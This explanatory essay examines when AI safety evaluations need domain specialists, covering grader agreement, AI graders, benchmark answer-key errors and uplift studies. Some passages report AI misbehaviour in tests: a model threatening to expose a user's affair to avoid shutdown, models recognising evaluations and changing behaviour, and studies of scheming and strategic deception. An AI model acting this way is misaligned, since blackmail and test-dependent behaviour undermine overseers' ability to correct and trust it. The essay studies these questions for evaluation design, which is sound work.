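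Anthropic advises pairing technical measurement specialists with subject-matter experts. According to Ryan, the technical researchers help determine how to sample and score responses, while the domain experts identify realistic risks and establish what an appropriate response is. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives psychologists, biologists and political scientists as examples of these experts, depending on the risk. This division of work fits the four levels well. However, the technical specialists may be machine learning researchers, so a developer could follow the advice without hiring a psychometrician.

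Some choices, such as how to score a conversation, need both a machine learning researcher and a specialist, because the scoring rule is a few lines of code that depend on a judgment about what harms people. Anthropic tests models in simulated conversations, and Business Standard reports that a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule is sensible when a user is slowly extracting instructions for a romance scam, because one lapse is enough to cause harm. In a crisis conversation, a clinician might want to score a clumsy reply that the model corrects in its next message differently from one that leads the user to leave.

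Even an evaluation with heavy medical involvement can hide the cases that matter most. Physicians helped build HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, which reports an overall score. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable*, which the research institute RAND posted in 2026, reanalysed the benchmark's mental health content and identified 332 conversations. Of these, 26.8% were about postpartum depression, 4.5% about suicidal crisis, 1.5% about eating disorders and 0.9% about psychosis.

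That is about 89 conversations on postpartum depression, 15 on suicidal crisis, five on eating disorders and three on psychosis. If every conversation counts equally, a model that scored zero on all 15 crisis conversations would lose at most 0.3 percentage points from its average over the full 5,000. Reporting the crisis result separately would reveal such a failure, but 15 conversations are too few for a precise estimate. If a model handled 12 of them well, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from roughly 55% to 93%. A psychiatrist and a statistician would have to ask for many more crisis conversations to support a claim about suicidal users.

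In a sample of 500 conversations, the reanalysis found mental health scores between 3.4 points below and 4.7 points above the overall scores on a 100-point scale. These gaps are modest, and the reanalysis does not show that any particular model fails in a crisis. The stronger argument for separate reporting is that "mental health" is itself a broad background concept, and a good score on it mostly reflects conversations about topics other than suicide, psychosis or eating disorders.

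### Should models take tests designed for people?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against using psychology's tests on AI systems, even when psychology defines the construct being measured. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse to measure.

Their argument rests on how psychologists build a test. They start with a theory of a trait, write questions that should reflect it, give them to a large sample from a defined population and use the answers to work out how each question relates to the trait. In a simple version, a person's answer to question $i$ is

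$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the person's true level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the answer reflects it, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Psychologists estimate the loadings from people's answers. If the loadings are different for language models, the same total score no longer has the same meaning. The condition that a fair comparison needs is measurement invariance: members of two groups with the same level of the trait must have the same distribution of answers.

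Suppose a personality test includes the statements "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", each rated from 1 to 5, with the second scored in reverse. A model that answers 4 to both scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. In one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, human averages across five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66. The model therefore looks like an ordinary person even though it gave the same answer to two opposite statements. Earlier work by Sühr and others found that some models do give constant answers like this.

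This is a strong argument against borrowing tests without checking them, and Wallach and colleagues also write that they do not want evaluators to transfer human tests naively. But it gives little reason to leave out the specialists, since comparing loadings between groups is routine work for a psychometrician and few machine learning teams would think to do it.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) offers a middle position. It found a method from psychology useful, but only after someone who understood language models had changed it. This Oxford master's thesis, by a co-author of the benchmark review, took the statistical models that psychologists use to infer mental abilities from test scores and applied them to benchmark results from many language models. Unchanged, the statistical models mostly recovered a stand-in for each language model's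 size, which has no equivalent in human testing. Kearns then built a version that accounts for size separately. It fitted the data better than the psychologists' approach and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method from computer science.

The dispute becomes easier to settle once a team asks whether the construct describes a person or the model. A suicidal crisis happens to a person, so psychiatry's definition applies in full, even if that person is talking to a chatbot. "Personality" or "intelligence" in a safety claim describes the model, so the team needs evidence that the human definition applies. Manipulation can involve either. A psychologist can help determine whether a user acted against their own judgement, but has much less authority on whether the chatbot intended this, which is a question about software.

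### Constructs that come from AI research

Some constructs do not come from an older field. Machine learning researchers defined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and scheming, the pursuit of hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They might therefore seem able to measure both without outside specialists.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of an AI system, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping the copies running). For each study and property, three of the authors separately rated construct validity, external validity and content validity, which here means whether the test covers the whole property.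 They settled disagreements by majority vote. If any of the three ratings was "insufficient", the study's evidence counted only as speculative.

No property reached the highest grade of evidence, "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, and Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly plausible" based on seven assessments. They were unsure whether the behaviour in those studies was deception in pursuit of a goal or a pattern triggered by artificial prompts. No study had high external validity, which may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties because nobody can responsibly let a model really try to escape. Uuk and colleagues also had to omit a standard check, comparison with an established measure of the same thing, because no such measure exists.

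Situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". The main difficulty was distinguishing self-knowledge from memorised text. A model that correctly names its developer may have worked something out about itself or may be repeating its training data.

That verdict covers models available up to mid-2025, and later evidence has superseded it for behaviour in tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes models that in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The existence of this behaviour is therefore no longer in doubt, but measuring it is still a problem, and Anthropic accepts that its measurements are imperfect and may miss cases.

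Awareness of a test also has complex effects, and may make a model behave worse rather than better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test works and what it rewards. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about the test's purpose help explain the gap. A yes-or-no measure of evaluation awareness would miss this, because two models can both recognize the test and draw different conclusions about what the evaluator wants.

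Experimental psychologists face a version of this problem, and they call the cues that let participants guess an experiment's purpose and act accordingly "demand characteristics". Their usual precautions include cover stories, control groups that see the same cues, and interviews afterwards about what participants thought was going on. The first two transfer fairly well to AI systems. Interviews are weaker because a model may describe its own reasoning inaccurately. Uuk and colleagues likewise recommend tests of deceptive behaviour over self-reports.

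Past research on animal minds shows how evaluators can misinterpret behaviour. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many scheming evaluations for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and inviting exaggerated conclusions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute compared them to studies in the 1970s in which excited researchers misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. When researchers reviewed video of one chimpanzee, Nim, they found that he had often imitated what his teacher had just signed.

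In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails showing that a user planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately closed off its other options, and they argue, reasonably, that extreme examples show people what the risks look like. One clean case is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it tends to do it, or does it to preserve itself, requires comparisons. For example, evaluators could keep the affair in the scenario and remove the shutdown. If the model still made threats at the same rate, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

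Psychologists and animal researchers can therefore help design these tests, although their fields have no definition of scheming. Machine learning researchers have an advantage over primatologists because they can run the same scenario thousands of times and change a single sentence between runs. Unlike a chimpanzee, however, a model may have read about the experiment. For constructs like these, the second test does not require a domain specialist. A team may still need an experimental psychologist or a statistician because the method is unproven, which the fourth test covers.

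### Questions for the first hour

A team can usually settle this test in an hour with the safety claim and about 20 sample outputs in front of it.

1. What does the key word in the claim mean, in two sentences that do not mention the dataset or the score? If nobody can write them, the team isn't ready to choose tasks.
2. Does a textbook, diagnostic manual, professional guideline or law in another field define the word or record a dispute about it? A quick search is normally enough to find out. If so, someone who works in that field should help to write the definition.
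3. Does the word describe something that happens to a person, or a property of the model? If it is a human trait that the claim attributes to a model, the team should add a psychometrician to check whether the borrowed definition fits.
4. What is the laziest model that could get a perfect score? If the answer is one that refuses everything, and a practitioner would call that model harmful, the team has chosen the wrong measure.
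5. When two people label the 20 outputs separately, using only the written definition, why do they disagree? Clearer instructions will fix careless reading. Disagreement about what the word means is a reason to call in the field that uses it.
6. Which cases would do the most damage if the model got them wrong, and how many test items cover them? If there are only three, the average score is almost no evidence about those cases.

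If the team is still unsure, it can send its two-sentence definition to one practitioner and ask what is missing. If the practitioner names a category of harm the team had not considered, the team needs a specialist.

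## Does judging the answers take a specialist?

The third test is whether the person marking the model's answers needs training in the subject. Anyone with the answer key can mark multiple-choice virology questions, but it may take a clinician to judge a reply to someone who feels hopeless, even if the reply contains no technical terms.

### Three kinds of answer

A program can check some answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. When such a check exists, it is usually better than asking a person or an AI model to read the transcript. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which AI agents could change an airline's or a shop's database. Two people labelled 120 of them and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade. An AI grader that read the conversations passed at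 least 10 of the 11, although it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it marked a conversation twice. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one.

The rule worked only because a person had recorded in advance which tasks required a change. Deciding that for airline bookings takes a careful reading of the policy, but for software that alters prescriptions it would take a pharmacist or a doctor.

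Any careful reader can check a second kind of answer if they have something reliable to compare it with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers separately graded a model's answers to legal questions, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement was very high even after correction for chance (0.88), and the paper concludes that reliable grading was feasible without specialised legal expertise. Two non-lawyers could still misread a text in the same way, but a lawyer would probably add little when the task is to compare one text with another.

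Only someone trained in the field can check the rest. Suppose the chatbot in the virus example explains a dying cell culture in a way the answer key doesn't list. The explanation may be wrong, or it may be a good idea that the key's author didn't think of. A generalist, meaning a careful person without that training, can see only that the answer differs from the key.

### Specialists and the answer key

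Even when a program marks the answers, someone has to write the answer key. The classic evidence that writing one takes training is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts in those fields. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the original results. Highly skilled people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after excluding questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes.

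GPQA is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest subset, and later models have done much better. But its evidence about people still holds, and it suggests that a team can't make up for the lack of a chemist by searching the web.

The Virology Capabilities Test applies the same approach to a safety question. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for the language model Beam, virology experts developed and reviewed the questions. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting that could serve harmful as well as legitimate research, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The report treats the test as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

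Experts can still produce an answer key with errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many contributors. The research organisation FutureHouse later audited the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

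Two features of how the benchmark was built help explain this. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The organisers also kept only questions that leading models failed. This favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked as failing, and the question stays in.

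Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, ran its own check and estimated that 18% of the answers in these subjects were disputed. The estimate rose to 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count an answer as disputed.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem and answer, several AI models attempted it eight times, and a further group of experts decided what to do with it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, labelling each uncertain question with the kind of expertise that might settle it. Some repairs fixed ambiguous wording or faulty explanations rather than wrong answers. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or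 answer was wrong. The errors had made the models look less capable than they were, which is the dangerous direction for a safety evaluation.

A team can look for such errors without re-checking everything. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, took the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, shuffled them with 20 that every model had answered correctly, and sent the list to 17 groups with domain experts. The groups flagged 19 of the 40 for revision and two for removal. They attributed many of the near-universal failures to ambiguous phrasing or multiple defensible answers rather than to the difficulty of the subject.

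*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) offers a useful way to record what such an audit finds. A physicist from the right subfield first decides whether the question and its answer key are sound, then whether the model's answer is correct, allowing for equivalent formulas and different conventions. Each failure is then labelled as an error in the benchmark, in the grading or in the model, and only the model's own errors are evidence about what it can do.

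### A pilot with specialists and generalists

A practical way to find out who can grade open-ended answers is to run a trial. The team gives about 100 replies of the kind the evaluation will produce to two specialists and at least one generalist. All the graders use the same rubric and work without seeing each other's grades.

Here is an invented example in which two clinicians rate a chatbot's replies to people in distress as safe or unsafe.

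| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: safe | 60 | 10 |
| Clinician A: unsafe | 8 | 22 |

The clinicians agree on 82 of the 100 replies, so raw agreement is 82%. Some of that would happen by luck, because both of them call most replies safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each clinician kept the same overall rates but assigned grades at random. Clinician A calls 70% of replies safe and clinician B calls 68% safe, so

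$$p_e = (0.70 \times 0.68) + (0.30 \times 0.32) = 0.572$$

and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.572}{1 - 0.572} \approx 0.58$$

This is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb, so the team can use the 82 agreed replies as a provisional standard, but it should find out what caused the disagreement on the other 18.

The generalist's grades on the 82 agreed replies look like this.

| | Both clinicians: safe | Both clinicians: unsafe |
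|---|---|---|
| Generalist: safe | 57 | 12 |
| Generalist: unsafe | 3 | 10 |

The generalist matched the clinicians on 67 of the 82 replies, which is again 82%, but passed 12 of the 22 unsafe replies. A reader given only the agreement figure could conclude that the generalist is as good as a second clinician. Marking every reply safe without reading it would have matched the clinicians 73% of the time.

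Because of this error, the generalist finds only 16% of these 82 replies unsafe, while the clinicians find 27% unsafe. With only 22 unsafe replies, the miss rate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 73%), but even a 35% miss rate is too high to support a claim that the chatbot is safe in a crisis. The comparison also favors the generalist because it leaves out 18 harder replies on which the clinicians disagreed.

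So the main measure is the share of unsafe replies that generalists catch, and the team should set the minimum acceptable share before the pilot. If generalists catch nearly all of them and raise few false alarms, any careful reader can do the grading. If they don't, the team can either use specialists or rewrite the rubric and repeat the pilot on new replies. Comparing generalists with specialists isn't meaningful until the specialists agree with each other.

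Real studies have found the same pattern. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected about 9,000 replies from one of OpenAI's models to posts by Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. The team, which included a clinical psychologist, defined behaviours to look for in the replies. One was endorsement, which meant agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was in the wrong. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, though it correctly cleared 86% of the replies without endorsement.

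The lay raters also found replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed users' accounts more. A developer that asked users which reply they preferred would therefore probably not notice this difference in endorsement. Chi and colleagues argue that endorsement could plausibly make a conflict or a low mood worse, but they did not show that it harmed anyone.

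High raw agreement with low kappa has also occurred in a real study. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two domain experts judged whether a model's counselling replies were harmful. An AI grader agreed with them between 78% and 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

### How far clinicians agree

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion is a specific thing a reply should or shouldn't do, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. An AI model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each reply meets each criterion.

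To check that grader, OpenAI had physicians mark a separate set of replies against 34 criteria that applied across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 resulting grades from 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Differences between individual physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in grades, so a few harsh or lenient doctors did not cause most of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation remained after accounting for the physician and the criterion, so it was specific to the particular case. The doctors agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between. This is partly true by construction, because Borgohain and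 Mariathas measured a reply's quality by how many doctors passed it. But a weaker version of the pattern remained when they left out the grade they were trying to predict.

OpenAI also brought in clinicians for its work on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on chatbots. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal replies or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

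The clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies. This raw figure overstates their reliability because it includes agreement by chance. If each clinician called 70% of replies desirable, for instance, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between about 0.31 and 0.45. The reported improvement is large enough that it probably holds despite this disagreement, but a claim that a particular reply is acceptable would be much less reliable.

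Two studies from 2026 show that the way clinicians are asked to grade greatly affects how well they agree. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, on criteria such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle more than two graders.

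Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four models on eight five-point scales, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists' agreement was low, with an overall alpha of 0.15. By another measure, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the replies. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most, and they disagreed least on replies about ADHD.

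Bentley's clinicians had better instructions, which explains some of the gap between 0.77 and 0.15. After training and practice, they filled in a form with 30 specific, defined items. The psychiatrists had a 90-minute session and broader scales, and they saw single replies without the rest of the conversation. But all six of Bentley's clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, whereas Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. Colleagues at one company may agree with each other more than the profession does. Even so, the most common disagreement among Bentley's clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

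### What to do when specialists disagree

The first things to try are a better rubric and better information about each case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If a user asks whether a dose is safe without mentioning age or weight, two doctors may assume different patients. Adding those details to the test case may help more than adding a third doctor. Most of the disagreement will remain, though, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

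*VERA-MH* (2026) attributes its AI graders' agreement of at least 0.77 with human experts partly to its rubric's narrower questions and step-by-step structure. One disagreement among the psychiatrists shows why narrow questions help. On the scale for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", one of the three gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5, and would give a high score only if the chatbot said that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

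Jafari and colleagues are only partly right to regard this as a conflict of values that no rubric can remove. The rubric can include a separate item on whether the reply said it came from an AI, which any reader can check. The developer has to decide whether every reply should say so, and publish that policy. The psychiatrists could then give identical grades while still disagreeing about the policy.

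If disagreement remains after this, the team should report the spread. In the pilot, clinician A found 30% of replies unsafe and clinician B found 32%, but they agreed on only 22% being unsafe, and 40% were considered unsafe by at least one of them. A developer that publishes "about 31%" hides that range. The 40% deserves attention when a developer claims that a chatbot is safe, because it counts every reply that a qualified person considered unsafe.

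Some cases have no single right answer. In interviews, one of the three psychiatrists described looking first for anything that could hurt the user. Another worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. Both are reasonable ways to practise. If one scores a reply 4 and the other scores it 2, the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgement. The team can count as failures only the replies that every specialist rejects, and list the contested ones separately with reasons. It then has to say whose standard it used for the final claim, which is more honest than averaging the scores.

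### Can AI models replace specialist graders?

A serious objection is that an AI grader might be no worse than a specialist, if specialists disagree with each other as much as these studies suggest. Strong models now have broad knowledge of medicine, law and biology, and they can grade thousands of replies overnight without getting tired.

Some of the evidence supports this. In HealthBench, the AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated part of that check with 6,200 of the physicians' grades and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, against the original 0.709. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the grader identifies criteria that a reply met and criteria that it missed. It is a better choice than raw agreement here because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would match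 that share of their grades but get a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

Other results are even more favourable to AI graders. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The AI grader agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparison covered only ten pairs of reports. In the study of emotional support, two AI graders agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters on the behaviour that lay people often missed. For that task, an AI grader would have been a better substitute for a clinician than a crowd of lay people.

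When Bentley and colleagues treated an AI grader as one more rater alongside three clinicians, agreement (alpha) was 0.76, about the same as the 0.77 among the clinicians alone. Alpha between the AI and the clinicians' consensus was higher, at 0.81, but comparing that figure with 0.77 slightly favors the AI, because a consensus of three people is a steadier target than any one of them.

An AI grader with high overall agreement can still miss dangerous replies. Four AI graders caught between 77% and 85% of the "high potential for harm" ratings, so even the best missed about one in seven. Agreement also varied with the chatbot being graded. The grader with an overall agreement of 0.81 reached 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. Each chatbot's figure comes from just 30 conversations, and the grader was itself GPT-4o, but the gap is a reason not to assume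 that a grader checked on one chatbot will work as well on the next.

The source of an answer matters in law too. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, used a formal test of whether an AI grader could replace a human reviewer. The AI passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models when its grades were compared with those of the expert who created the task. Only a few reviewers took part, so the result is only suggestive. But safety evaluations grade the output of language models, and a grader that works well on student essays may not work well there.

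AI graders also don't err in a consistent direction. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the AI grader was stricter than licensed clinicians, scoring clinical safety almost a full point lower on average. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI graders were all more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 replies, and combining their verdicts did not bring them closer to the clinicians'. *PatientAgentBench* describes strictness as desirable, which is true up to a point, but training a model to satisfy an overly strict grader could encourage needless refusals.

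Pooling AI graders also failed in another study. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists and AI graders made the same head-to-head comparisons of answers to doctors' questions. The two groups generally agreed on which AI tool was best but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.47 for the grader based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and about zero for a panel of AI graders. These graders had received no examples to learn from, so the result is a reason for caution about using AI graders without them.

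AI graders are hardest to judge near the line between pass and fail, because easy cases dominate most agreement figures. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners and 26 AI graders on 15 sets of marks for Thai bar exam essays. All 29 agreed on 12 sets. On the other three, one examiner disagreed with the other two, and a couple of the AI graders gave scores in between. Their overall correlation with the lone examiner made them seem to side with that examiner, but it came from the 12 easy sets.

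Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations reflects these problems. It advises evaluators to calibrate AI graders against labels from human experts, report the level of agreement and read a sample of transcripts by hand. It recommends involving experts particularly in borderline cases. It also suggests grading with a model other than those under test, and lists having a model grade itself or a related model as a common fault. As a rough guide, it proposes at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler single replies.

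Most of these comparisons used models that developers have since surpassed, and a newer grader may well do better. The only way to establish that is to compare it with expert labels, so the objection supports using fewer specialist hours and not doing without specialists. What the labels buy is knowledge of the grader's errors, which a team can use to correct its results. Suppose an AI grader makes the same mistakes as the generalist in the pilot. It catches 45% of unsafe replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). If it then flags 15% of a much larger set of replies, an estimate of the true share is

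$$\frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.15 + 0.95 - 1}{0.45 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.25$$

So about 25% of the replies are unsafe, not 15%. The formula assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the larger set as in the pilot. That would not hold if the team deliberately included many borderline cases in the pilot, so the experts should also label a random sample. A statistician should work out the uncertainty, which is large when the pilot has only 22 unsafe replies.

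*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) made a correction of this kind on real data. It used an AI grader to detect when a model had reached the right answer to a science problem by a shortcut instead of sound reasoning. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing the grader's verdicts, and their labels matched the grader's 71.6% of the time. In chemistry, kappa was only 0.16. Correcting for the grader's errors raised the estimated share of shortcuts in chemistry for the three strongest models from about 21% to about 38%.

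Expert labels can be wrong too, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam show, and this will matter more as models overtake specialists in some subjects. Before counting a disagreement between a strong AI grader and an expert as the AI's mistake, the team should have a second expert review both answers and the reasons for them, without knowing which came from the AI. Zhai and colleagues similarly used repeated attempts by models to find questions where the official answer looked doubtful, and left the decision to experts. The AI may turn out to be right if the disagreement is over a factual question about a cell culture. If it is over whether a reply to a suicidal user was good enough, the second expert may find both verdicts defensible, and the team should then add the reply to the list of contested cases.

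## Has the measurement method been shown to work?

The fourth test is whether anyone has shown that the measurement method works for the claim it has to support. Checking this is called validation, and it usually needs a trial designer, a statistician or a psychometrician more than it needs another virologist.

### What counts as validation

A validated method gives repeatable scores. If the team runs the same questions next week, or another grader marks them, the chatbot should get roughly the same result. Poor repeatability limits how strongly scores can correlate with real outcomes. If two runs of a test correlate at only 0.5 across models, we should expect its scores to correlate with any real outcome at no more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

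The scores should also correlate with the outcome that matters. In the virus example, novices should get further with a chatbot that scores 80% than with one that scores 40%. Evaluators can check this only by measuring the novices' progress separately. Finally, the result needs external validity, meaning that it should also hold for other users, tasks and settings.

Some tests need little evidence that the method works because the task is itself the outcome being measured. A model that finds the hidden flag in one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests has broken into that computer. To claim that the model can break into similar computers, the team mostly needs to test it on enough of them. But a claim that it could break into a bank whose staff are watching the network is a prediction, and the team needs evidence that models that succeed in the test also tend to succeed against defenders.

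Evaluators sometimes plant errors in published laboratory protocols and ask a model to find them. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, points out that success at this is not direct evidence that the model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, although the two abilities may overlap. One difference is that the planted error is in the text the model is given. A novice with a dying cell culture may have followed a correct protocol badly, and may not tell the chatbot about a mistake they never noticed.

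A virologist can confirm that the planted errors are real and would ruin an experiment. A measurement specialist would ask whether the models that find more of these errors also help people fix more failed experiments. To find out, the team could ask the virologist for failed experiments with known causes, have novices work on them with several models, and compare the novices' success rate with each model to that model's score on the planted errors. A statistician would warn that five models are too few, since even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99.

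Evaluation teams seem more likely to include an expert in the subject being tested, such as a virologist, than an expert in measurement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 12 had domain experts on the team and eight had social scientists. Not every social scientist is an expert in measurement, so these counts are only a rough guide.

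### From question sets to uplift studies

For several years, models did worse than experts on biology questions, so developers could use these questions to help rule out danger. That stopped working in early 2025. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear what a high score meant for a novice working in a laboratory. Finding out requires an uplift study, ideally one that randomly assigns who gets the AI system.

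OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of GPT-4. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half had GPT-4 as well. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks, each covering a stage in creating a biological threat. On a 10-point accuracy scale, average scores with GPT-4 were 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the others, but neither difference was statistically significant.

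The study was strong on domain expertise. Biosecurity specialists wrote the tasks and marking schemes, and the expert graders did not know who had used the model. Its weaknesses were mostly in measurement. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, it could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. The experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 may partly reflect refusals. The headline result also depended on OpenAI's decision to correct for multiple comparisons. OpenAI noted that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant.

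The study also measured access to information, which is only part of what an attacker needs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off.

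Using harmless materials, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Much of the trial's credibility comes from features that a virologist might not think to add. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and an independent statistician ran the randomisation. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed them across the groups, so the assessors did not know which ones came from AI users. The team lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial had ended, but the researchers had not yet seen who was in which group,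 so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either one.

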